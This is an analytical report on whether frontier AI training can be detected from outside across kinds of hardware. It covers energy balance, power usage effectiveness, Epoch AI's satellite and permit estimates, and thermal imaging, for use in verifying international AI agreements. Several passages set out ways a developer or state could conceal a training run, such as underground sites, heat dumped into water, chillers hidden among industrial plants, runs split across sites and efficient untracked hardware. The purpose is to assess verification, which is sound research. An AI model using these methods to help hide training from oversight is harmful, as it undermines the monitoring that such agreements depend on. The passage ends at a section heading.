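# Power, heat and buildings as signs of frontier AI training on any kind of hardware

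## How computation becomes power demand, heat and buildings

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, by running an enormous amount of arithmetic over text, images and other data. Developers do this in data centers, which are buildings full of computers with their own power supply and cooling plant. The largest training runs now draw hundreds of megawatts, about as much as a mid-sized city. A load that size needs a substation, backup generators and rows of cooling machines, and much of this equipment stands outdoors. Such equipment is an example of a signature, which is anything observable from outside a facility that indicates what the facility is or does.

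Almost all large training runs so far have used digital chips, mainly GPUs (graphics processing units) from the American company Nvidia. Engineers are also building processors that compute with light, analog currents, thermal noise or superconducting circuits, and they hope these will use far less electricity per calculation. A frontier training run is one that uses about as much computation as the largest of its time. It is an open question whether the signatures of such a run would remain if it used these processors. Any that did would be substrate-independent, meaning that they hold whatever hardware does the computing. The question matters outside engineering because several proposals for international agreements on AI rely on large runs being hard to hide.

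### One joule from the grid to the cooling plant

A watt is one joule of energy per second, so a site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) takes in 100 million joules every second. The electricity arrives at high voltage, 13.8 kilovolts in the layout that *EasyRider* (2026) describes and 35 kilovolts in the example in *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026). Transformers lower this to a few hundred volts. The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries and electronics that bridges outages, to the racks, where power supplies convert it to direct current at around 50 volts. Regulators next to the chip lower that to the roughly one volt the processor needs.

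Each of these stages loses some electricity as heat. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at 2–3% in the site's own distribution lines, 2–4% in the uninterruptible supply, 4–6% in the rack's power supply and 8–12% in the regulators. Cooling also uses electricity, from about 7% of a site's total at efficient large data centers to over 30% at less efficient company ones, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*.

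At a well-run site with mid-range losses, where everything other than the computers uses a sixth of the electricity, about 0.05 J of the joule warms the transformers and the uninterruptible supply, and 0.12 J runs the pumps, fans, chillers and lights. The remaining 0.83 J enters the servers. Their power supplies lose 0.04 J and the regulators 0.08 J, leaving roughly 0.71 J for the processors, memory and other chips.

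A digital chip computes by charging and discharging microscopic wires and transistor gates. Half the energy it draws for each charge turns to heat in the circuit's resistance during charging, and the other half turns to heat during discharging, so none of it stays in the result. Even when a finished model with a trillion 16-bit weights is written to flash memory, the electric charge that holds the weights stores well under one joule.

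Light does leave the building through optical fibers, but a transmitter typically emits a few thousandths of a watt, so even a hundred thousand outgoing fibers would carry off only some hundreds of watts. For the site as a whole the balance is:

electrical power in = heat out + power going into storage + power leaving as signals

Over any period longer than a few hours, the heat released equals the electricity used to within a tiny fraction, because batteries discharge the energy they store and signals carry away a negligible amount. Chip makers take this for granted when they specify a chip's thermal design power, which the glossary of *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) defines as the most heat from the chip that its cooling system has to remove.

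Air or a liquid loop carries heat from the chip to a heat exchanger, and chillers, cooling towers or large outdoor radiators then release it to the atmosphere. The electricity that runs a chiller's compressor also becomes heat, so the site has to remove heat equal to all the electricity it draws, not just the servers' share.

This balance does not depend on transistors. The laser light in a photonic processor becomes heat when a detector or the material around it absorbs the light. A superconducting circuit gives off very little heat, but it operates a few degrees above absolute zero, and the refrigerator that moves this heat to room temperature adds hundreds of times as much. The choice of hardware changes how much heat leaves the machine and at what temperature. The site's designers decide where the heat is released, which need not be the roof. *Verification methods for international AI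 agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water as evasion techniques.

### Units, and a worked example

The usual unit for an amount of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses, and facility power is everything the site uses, including cooling and conversion losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. At a PUE of 1.2, the site uses an extra 0.2 watts for each watt of IT power. The average in this year's survey of operators was 1.52, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), but new large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower.

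*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips as an example. The H100 is common enough that analysts count other hardware in H100-equivalents. A machine with eight of these chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's IT power is up to 25.5 MW, not counting storage and networking between the machines. At a PUE of 1.2, the facility draws about 31 MW and gives off the same amount of heat. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the run achieves 40% of that, the cluster performs about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days and the site uses 73 gigawatt-hours. That is roughly 3.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP at the servers and 3.8 at the site's meter.

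The same relation works for any hardware:

facility power = (total FLOP ÷ seconds of training) × IT energy per FLOP × PUE

A developer who wants to draw less power can therefore train a smaller model, train it over a longer period, use machines that need less energy per operation, or cut the overhead. Cutting the overhead would reduce power only slightly, because PUE is already near 1.2. Training for longer has a larger effect, since a run that takes twice as long needs half the power.

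PUE can be misleading when the hardware changes. A superconducting computer's PUE runs into the hundreds if its refrigerator counts as cooling, because the IT power is then tiny, but looks excellent if the refrigerator counts as part of the computer. The facility uses the same amount of electricity either way, so comparisons between kinds of hardware should use facility energy. The efficiency multiplier does this by dividing the facility energy that a stated baseline needs for a training run by the facility energy that the new hardware needs for the same run.

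Figures from permits and grid applications can overstate how much power a site uses, because the capacity it requests from its utility includes design margins and spare equipment. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers use only about half of the capacity they request on average, so a site with a 100 MW connection may well produce about 50 MW of heat.

The computers take up little room. Mughees and colleagues report that a rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin NVL72 system uses 190 to 230 kilowatts, so 100 MW of IT power fits into about 500 racks, each the size of a large refrigerator. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects a further fourfold rise by 2027. But the amount of transformer, generator and cooling equipment depends on total power, so packing the same power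 into fewer racks shrinks the hall without much changing the yard outside.

### Two claims in one

The idea that power and heat reveal frontier training on any hardware depends on two claims. The first is that the heat released equals the energy used, which follows from conservation of energy and is true of every processor. The second is that a frontier run uses enough energy for an outsider to notice, which is true of present machines but might not hold for more efficient ones. Hardware 10 times as efficient would reduce the 31 MW cluster's load to about 3 MW, roughly that of a large hospital.

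Frontier runs can remain conspicuous even as hardware improves, because developers can use the efficiency gains to do more computation, as they have so far. In the data that Sastry and colleagues use, the computation behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023, which is a factor of four a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that chip performance per watt has risen by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Dividing 4 by 1.6 suggests that the power behind the largest runs grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, though the two figures cover different periods. The worrying case is a developer with far better hardware than everyone else, who could match the frontier of the day on a fraction of its power.

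Whether a data center's power demand is noticeable also depends on its surroundings. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) reports that, among the operators surveyed, the share of data centers with 30 MW or more of IT capacity doubled from 12% in 2023 to 24% this year. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would hardly stand out among them. The largest AI data centers would stand out more. A typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest under construction in 2025 will use 20 times as much, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*.

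### The kinds of hardware

GPUs and similar digital chips represent numbers as bits and calculate by switching transistors. They use a large part of their energy to move numbers between memory and the arithmetic units. In the market data Smith and colleagues use, 73% of the AI accelerators shipped in 2024 were GPUs and 27% were custom digital chips such as Google's TPUs.

Photonic processors do part of their arithmetic with light. They encode numbers in the brightness or phase of a laser beam, multiply by passing the beam through elements whose settings represent the weights, and add by collecting several beams on one detector. Memory and most other functions are still electronic, so the machine also needs data converters to turn digital numbers into analog signals and back.

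Analog in-memory computing stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell in a grid and computes with it there. A voltage on a row drives a current through each cell in proportion to its weight, and the currents add up along the columns. This avoids much of the traffic to and from memory, but the grid needs data converters at its edges.

Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. Their circuits exchange brief pulses and use little energy while no pulses arrive, so the chips suit tasks where most of the network is inactive most of the time. Some are digital and some are analog.

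Thermodynamic computers use the random thermal fluctuations that other designs suppress. An engineer sets up a circuit so that its noise settles into a chosen probability distribution, then reads samples from it. The field is young, and the approach best suits tasks that need random sampling.

Superconducting logic uses circuits that have no electrical resistance and typically represent bits as tiny pulses of magnetic flux. Each switching event uses very little energy, but the circuits work only at a few kelvin, and the refrigerator that cools them is a sizable industrial machine at room temperature.

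Developers of several of these machines claim that they use much less energy than GPUs, but the claims often cover only the arithmetic. A site's total power demand also includes the lasers, converters, memory and refrigerators.

### Who relies on detectability, and who doubts it

Sastry and colleagues make the best-known argument that large-scale computing is easy to find. They hold that governments can regulate AI through computing power because it is detectable, excludable (an owner can deny others the use of a chip), quantifiable, and produced by a very concentrated supply chain. They call AI supercomputers "highly detectable and thereby governable" because these need tens of thousands of chips, dozens of megawatts (at the time of writing), buildings as large as several football fields, and construction that involves permits and power allocation. They concede that an operator might put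 a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, or spread the training over many sites, and that someone who has found a data center still doesn't know what runs in it.

Wasil and colleagues rely on the same property. They propose using infrared imaging to find concealed sites and energy monitoring to estimate how much computing a site does. Converting the measured electricity into FLOP requires a value for the energy per FLOP, so inspectors have to guess what hardware the site uses. If an inspector assumed GPUs but the hardware was ten times as energy-efficient, they would underestimate the site's computation by a factor of ten.

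Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for hidden sites would work against a determined state, even one using ordinary GPUs. They consider a training run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centers. Each site's 5,000 chips need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they think is too little to be a useful sign. Some 500 data centers worldwide already exceed 10 MW and could house such a cluster, and rising efficiency makes these clusters smaller every year. They would rather track chips from the factory onward, since few plants can make them, although they think an agreement should ideally monitor data center construction too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also treat ruling out hidden data centers as necessary for verification, but they rank satellite images among the less robust supplements to chip security features, monitoring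 devices, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

The case for tracking chips is strong as long as frontier training needs chips from a few known factories. It is weaker for photonic or superconducting processors, which might come from a different production line and might not meet any current definition of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart themselves caution that specialized chips may not keep their near-monopoly on frontier work. Power and heat would then matter more as evidence, because measuring them doesn't require knowing in advance which hardware to count.

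The governance literature has barely examined power, heat and buildings as signs of AI training across different kinds of hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms by feasibility, but acknowledges that it does not systematically address neuromorphic, quantum or optical computing. It rates power monitoring as deployable today only for coarse detection, because a climate simulation can draw power much as a training run does. It also notes that no published study gives a false positive rate for identifying training by its power use.

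## What satellite images and permits show at existing AI data centers

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps the most detailed public record of what outsiders can see of AI data centers. It maps the largest sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. The database opened with 13 American sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025) and a year later covered 96 sites in several countries. Epoch AI puts their combined capacity at 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. It built the database to inform the public about the industry and hasn't tried to test whether a developer could hide a training run.

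### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI usually starts its search with a company announcement, a news report or a social media post, according to its *Methodology*. For example, its researchers learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. Knowing only that some of these were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the large buildings there by their likeness to an Amazon data center in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, such as the Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business) data centers they noticed while studying Meta's nearby Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio.

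Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units, backup generators and a substation. The cooling units stand around the building or on its roof, and from above they look like rectangles with fans on top. The generators, usually diesel, form a row along the building. The substation is typically a gray slab covered with boxes and cables in the United States, but in China it is often inside its own building, with only the cables showing.

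The cooling units are outdoors because AI racks use so much power in a small space. Racks in other data centers commonly use about 10 kilowatts, a tenth or less of what an AI rack uses, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Ordinary fans and air conditioners can't remove enough heat from AI racks. Most of the outdoor units are air-cooled chillers or cooling towers. An air-cooled chiller is a large refrigerator that blows outside air over its hot coils. A cooling tower lets some of the water evaporate, which removes much more heat per fan, and usually works with an indoor chiller.

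Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, with pixels 10 meters wide, are sharp enough to date land clearing and new buildings. Most of the other features require pixels of 50 centimeters or less, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of two sites by an analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database. Counting the fans on a chiller requires pixels of 30 centimeters or less. Recent images that sharp cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

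### From fans to megawatts

Outsiders can rarely see how much electricity a site draws, but the owner has to install enough cooling for all the heat it produces. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that "if you want to estimate power, cooling is pretty useful."

The researchers first identify the type of cooling. They then count the units and the fans on each, and measure the diameter of the fans and the floor space the unit takes up. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, they have worked out how these features relate to a unit's capacity, meaning the most heat it can remove. Two formulas turn the capacity into power:

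IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling plant removes along with heat from the computers. Peak PUE is the ratio of the facility's total power capacity to the power capacity of its computers. It tends to be slightly higher than the yearly average PUE because hot days require more cooling. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information about the site.

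Neither formula includes any property of the chips, so an analyst who counted the fans would estimate about the same facility power for any computer that gave off the same heat.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model puts the towers' combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document lists their nominal capacity as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry counts three gallons per minute as one cooling-tower ton, which equals 4,396 watts. The permit figure therefore converts to about 212 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

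The permit confirms the capacity of the cooling towers, not how much electricity the building uses. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building at only 79 MW, so treating the towers' capacity as IT power would overstate it by a factor of 2.7. Part of the gap is heat from the chillers' compressors, which accounts for a fifth of the standard cooling-tower ton, and spare capacity may explain more of it.

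At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns. Each building has rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans per chiller. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the site's power, some from direct reports and others from its own models of cooling and chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI considers 147 MW the most trustworthy.

The chip-based estimate starts with the roughly 50,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Building 1. Nvidia specifies 1.2 kW per chip in this type of rack, and Epoch AI multiplies by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server, storage and networking. The building should therefore need about 104 MW of IT power (50,000 × 1.2 kW × 1.74). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 103 MW. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, which is also 103 MW each. But the site's developer,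 Crusoe, had already reported that number, so Oracle's statement mainly shows that the companies agree.

### How far off the estimates can be

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has seen smaller errors in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. Where it had some other figure to compare with, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The comparison may make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researchers tuned it on the same reference data. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, so if it estimates 100 MW, there is an 80% chance that the real figure is between about 70 and 140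 MW.

They made a much larger error at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. They mistook the machines beside the building for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the machines were air-cooled. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*, hot water from the computers flows to cooling fins on each side of the building, and 172 fans, each 20 feet (6 meters) across, blow air over the fins. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists 369 MW of IT power for the first building. If all 172 fans serve that building, each handles roughly 2 MW, while each of the slightly smaller fans at Omaha can handle 15 MW. Analysts will probably see this design again, since Microsoft (2025) plans mostly zero-water cooling for its new data centers in the area.

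Forecasts of a site's final size are even less reliable. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW across four buildings by late 2027, with a warning that the figure was more speculative than most. Microsoft has since redesigned the site, and the projection is now 2.3 GW of IT power across eleven buildings in 2028.

Standard AWS buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, and the cooling model doesn't cover these buildings. Yet one data center of this type can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as racks get denser, but new hardware that gave off much less heat per rack could reverse that trend. Its owner might then be able to use this kind of building and do without the most informative outdoor equipment.

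### When a site starts running

Cooling equipment shows how much heat a site can remove, which is usually more than it needs to remove. Epoch AI estimates that average power consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, and a finished building may not be running at all. Its researchers therefore look for signs of activity. At Abilene in September 2025, Building 1 had its chillers in place and many cars neatly parked beside it, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete by March 2026, and Epoch AI expected them to be running by 1 April. But a post by Oracle implied that only Buildings 1 and 2 were operational on 22 April, and Epoch AI then moved its date for the other two to late May, according to its *Changelog*.

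Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* treats colored fringes around fans and water vapor above cooling towers as signs that a building at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is operating. The fringes appear in satellite images because many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, and the fan blades move in that time. Drone videos and thermal images sometimes help at other sites.

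Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips, and the database also includes sites with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so the approach isn't limited to Nvidia hardware. But all of these are digital chips that need a lot of power. The researchers judged that Horinger's western and southern zones have the cooling capacity typical of AI work and that the northern zone does not. If the northern zone contained AI processors that gave off very little heat, cooling capacity would not reveal them.

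### Announcements compared with images

Satellite images can also show whether a company's account of its construction is accurate. The Federation of American Scientists study followed a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth, so the announcement was accurate. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been only nearing completion in August. According to the study, the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised to have the site operational by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for the first phase, which fits the images much better.

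In a more extreme case, the energy company Fermi America writes on its website that its Project Matador is under construction, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images have shown no noticeable activity there for months. Both companies overstated their progress. A developer with something to hide would understate it or make no announcement, and then analysts might not know which site to look at.

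### Permits and gas turbines

Air quality permits are often the most useful documents. They cover diesel backup generators, which pollute the air when they run, and normally give the number of generators and the capacity of each. The application may also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. The total generator capacity is often close to the site's peak power, but Epoch AI warns that it can be much lower, and increasingly is at the largest AI data centers, so its researchers check the figure against other evidence.

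Sites that burn gas for their main supply need air permits for the turbines too. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, local authorities had offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 in April 2025. xAI began to remove the extra ones after public complaints, and the Federation of American Scientists study counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from October 2025. The study also compared a new substation in the images with one on the site that the local utility had labeled 150 MW. The two were about the same size, and the utility did plan to supply another 150 MW through the new one.

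Satellites can also detect turbine exhaust. TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over North America every hour, has detected nitrogen oxides from the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2, a newer xAI site with a demand of nearly 1 GW. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) found that the emissions rose as the plant started up and reached levels far above those expected from its permit. The emissions come from burning gas, so they would look the same whatever computers the plant supplied, and a data center powered by the grid would not have them. Each of the instrument's pixels covers 2 by 4.5 kilometers, so a small plant near a highway or a refinery would be hard to pick out.

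### Which cues depend on the hardware

The visible cues depend mainly on how much power a site uses and, for some cues, on how tightly its owner packs the machines. None of them requires the machines to be GPUs. The table also includes two less direct cues, the layout of racks in an unfinished building and the estimate of computing capacity, because they depend on the type of hardware.

| Cue | Depends on total power? | Depends on heat per floor area? | Depends on GPUs? | When it can mislead |
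|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | Partly, through the size of the site | Yes, cooler racks need more floor | No | The owner reuses an industrial site |
| Large data hall | Partly | Yes, for the same reason | No | Warehouses look similar |
| Outdoor cooling | Yes, for its size | Yes, for whether it has to be outdoors | No | Standard AWS buildings; misread cooling type |
| Backup generators | Yes | No | No | The owner installs less backup than peak power |
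| Substation | Yes | No | No | It is indoors, or serves a neighbor |
| Air permits | Yes, through generators and turbines | No | No | Plans change, or permits aren't public |
| Water permits | Yes, if the cooling evaporates water | Slightly, through the choice of cooling | No | Closed-loop cooling uses little water |
| Rack layout during construction | Partly | Yes | Partly, other machines may need other layouts | The roof soon covers it |
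| Estimate of computing capacity | Yes | No | Yes, it requires the chip type | The analyst assumes the wrong chip |

If new hardware needed a tenth of the energy for the same training run, all the cues in the "total power" column would shrink, though not necessarily in proportion. Large cooling towers and chiller plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, according to the figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), so a smaller site might have none. Substations can also be less informative than they look. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that a planned Stargate site at Lordstown, Ohio, will probably draw on a substation that already serves a Foxconn factory.

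A machine that gave off less heat per unit of floor area would need a larger building for the same total power. The hall would be easier to see, but the cooling might no longer need large units outside. In that case, an analyst would see what looked like a warehouse with an oversized substation. This is a weaker clue than rows of chillers, and other industries also need large substations.

Assumptions about GPUs cause the largest errors in the last row of the table. In November 2026 Epoch AI revised its list of the chips at Huawei's Wuhu site and cut the site's estimated computing capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while the power figure barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. These were all ordinary digital chips, and the range of computing capacity possible at a given power would be far wider with unfamiliar hardware.

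Analysts can be wrong even about whether a building contains AI hardware. Epoch AI counted five of Meta's ordinary data centers and a tent at Prometheus as part of the AI site until an industry expert corrected it in April 2026. Scher and Thiergart had already judged that satellite images were unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, though cooling may help distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from images. They still seem right about the number and type of chips, but too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites where analysts can identify the cooling equipment. Even at those sites, analysts can estimate only power capacity from images alone, not consumption.

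### Sites that nobody was hiding

The database covered an estimated 45% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026 (90% confidence interval 30% to 78%), up from about 15% a year earlier. Much of the missing capacity may be at sites the researchers haven't looked for, because they concentrate on the largest data centers and, with some exceptions, leave out those that began operating before 2024. The 45% is therefore not the chance that they would find a given site. Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity, and that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any news report or database.

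The estimate also depends on the world total of AI chips, which Epoch AI takes from its data on chip sales. A processor from an untracked factory would be missing from both the total and the map, so the 45% would stay the same however many of these processors a developer had secretly installed.

Gianluca Guidi, Francesca Dominici and colleagues at Harvard used satellite images to list 403 hyperscale data centers, the largest class, across the United States. They estimated that these sites used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year, according to Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers*. The 142 listed sites in Virginia account for about 15% of the state's electricity sales. Dominion Energy, the largest electricity seller there, says data centers account for 28% of its Virginia sales, according to Grist's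 *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Dominion doesn't supply the whole state and its figure includes smaller data centers. But the gap is wide enough that even this careful search in an open country probably missed a good deal of demand.

The sites in Epoch AI's database are mostly in the United States, where companies publicize their projects and many local governments put permits online. Five states account for 36 of the 96 sites. Other countries may have no public permits and less local news to start from. Satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, according to the Federation of American Scientists study, which is otherwise favorable to them. Even a very large building may look too generic to identify if the analyst doesn't already know its location.

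Epoch AI argues that gigawatt-scale data centers are hard to hide, much harder than the Manhattan Project was, because of their cooling equipment. This is plausible for a gigawatt of today's hardware, since few other buildings have so much equipment. But Epoch AI infers this from sites whose owners made little effort to hide them. Nobody has published a count of hidden AI data centers that analysts looked for and missed. If a state kept a 100 MW site out of the news and put its chillers among those of a chemical plant, analysts would have very little evidence to start from.

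## What thermal imaging can and cannot measure

A thermal camera measures how warm surfaces are, and it hardly registers the air or water vapor that carries away most of a data center's heat. Analysts use thermal images of data centers mostly to check whether equipment is running. If a state hid its chillers among those of a chemical plant, the heat would still have to come out, but a thermal camera would miss most of it.

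### Surface temperature and total heat

All objects give off infrared light, and warmer ones give off more. A thermal sensor on a satellite measures this light from surfaces visible from above, such as roofs, asphalt or treetops, and each pixel blends all the surfaces inside it. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) criticizes the common practice of treating surface temperatures derived from this light as the heat people feel, which also depends on air temperature, humidity and wind.

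The raw reading is a brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would glow as brightly as the surface does. Real materials emit less than a perfect emitter, and the ratio between the two is the material's emissivity. *Dynamics of Urban Heat Island in Lafia, Nasarawa State of Nigeria* (2025) converts one temperature into the other with a standard formula:

surface temperature = T ÷ (1 + (λT ÷ ρ) × ln ε)

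Here T is the brightness temperature in kelvin, λ is the wavelength (10.9 micrometers for the American satellite Landsat 8), ρ is a constant of 0.0144 meter-kelvins and ε is the emissivity. A roof with an emissivity of 0.95 that reads 300 K is actually at 303.5 K. Bare metal has a much lower emissivity and mostly reflects the cold sky, so a warm metal duct can look cold.

Suppose a data center releases 10 MW of heat through cooling units that cover 2,000 square meters. That is 5 kilowatts per square meter, about five times what the midday sun delivers, but little of it leaves as thermal radiation. A surface at 40°C in surroundings at 20°C radiates a net 126 watts per square meter at most, so units at that temperature radiate only about 0.25 MW, or 2.5% of the heat. They would have to be at roughly 280°C to radiate all of it. Fans carry away the rest, and if the air warms by 10°C as it passes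 through, they have to move about 830 cubic meters of it every second.

To calculate the total heat a site releases, an analyst needs the air flow and the rise in air temperature, and a thermal image gives neither. Two sites with equally warm cooling units can release very different amounts of heat if the fans at one of them move more air. Sunlight also makes the images harder to interpret, because a dark roof gets hot by day even if the building is empty. Night images avoid most of this problem, although concrete stays warm for hours after sunset.

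### Water use as a sign of heat

Heat removed by evaporative cooling is even harder to measure with a thermal camera. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so removing 100 MW by evaporation alone takes 42 kilograms of water a second, or roughly 3,600 tonnes a day. The vapor carries this energy as latent heat, which doesn't raise its temperature and is released only when the vapor condenses, perhaps kilometers away, so on a hot, dry day a working cooling tower can be cooler than the parking lot next to it.

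A utility's records would show a site using 3,600 tonnes of water a day, which is about 950,000 US gallons, or as much as some 3,000 American homes use. For a site with cooling towers, these records may be better evidence of heat than a thermal image. They give only a rough estimate of the heat, because towers also drain some water to flush out minerals and release some heat as warm air.

Low water use does not rule out a large AI data center, because a site can cool its machines without evaporating water. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a Wisconsin Public Radio report that Microsoft data centers use up to 8.4 million gallons of water a year. Evaporating all of that water would remove an average of 2.4 MW of heat, a tiny fraction of what a large AI building produces.

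### Satellites, aircraft and drones

Landsat 8 and 9 provide free thermal images. Each satellite repeats its path every 16 days, so together they cover a site every 8 days, according to *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026). Each thermal pixel is 100 meters wide and covers 10,000 square meters. If the 2,000 square meters of cooling units in the example were 15°C warmer than their surroundings, they would raise a pixel's average temperature by 3°C. *HeatMat* (2026) puts the accuracy of Landsat temperatures at about 3°C. Comparisons between neighboring pixels are more precise than that, so the site could well show up, but only as a warm square, and a dark roof could look the same.

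The British company SatVu sells much sharper images, with pixels 3.5 meters wide. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, failed in December 2023 after six months. HotSat-2 reached orbit on March 30, 2026 (SlashGear, *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*), and began commercial operations on June 29 (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026). Customers can now order new images. UP42's catalog page, *SatVu*, includes a HotSat-2 image of a data center in Abilene, Texas.

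In The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, compares his satellites with Landsat and its European counterparts: "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building." The pixel sizes support his comparison, since the 2,000 square meters of cooling units would fill about 160 HotSat pixels. The article's headline overstates what the camera can do. The camera can't see through walls, so it can detect heat inside a building only when that heat has warmed a wall or roof.

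Daily coverage also makes some images less sharp. UP42's *HotSat-1, 2023 archive* gives a revisit time of one day if the satellite could look up to 45 degrees to the side, but at 45 degrees its pixels were 6.8 meters wide. Clouds also block the view. The World Meteorological Organization's *HotSat Imager* lists the instrument's measurements as sensitive to cloud, although SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises investors monitoring "regardless of weather".

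The sensors also differ in wavelength. Objects near room temperature emit most strongly around 10 micrometers, in the long-wave band that Landsat uses. HotSat-2 uses the mid-wave band below 5 micrometers, where these objects emit less but emission rises faster with temperature, so hot machinery stands out. Reflected sunlight is also stronger in this band, which is presumably why the satellite doesn't use the shortest wavelengths by day. The German company constellr offers a long-wave alternative with pixels of 5 to 30 meters, according to its *Capability statement*.

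| Sensor | Pixel width | Wavelength | Revisit time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | Long-wave, about 11 micrometers | 8 days together | Blends cooling units with roofs and ground |
| constellr | 5–30 m | Long-wave, 8–12 micrometers | 1.5 days on average with two satellites | Cloud; specifications come from the vendor |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | Mid-wave, 3.7–4.95 micrometers at night, 4.3–4.95 by day | Daily | Cloud; coarser pixels at an angle |
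| Aircraft and drones | Usually well under 1 m | Depends on the camera | On request | Needs access to the airspace nearby |

### Rockdale and Memphis

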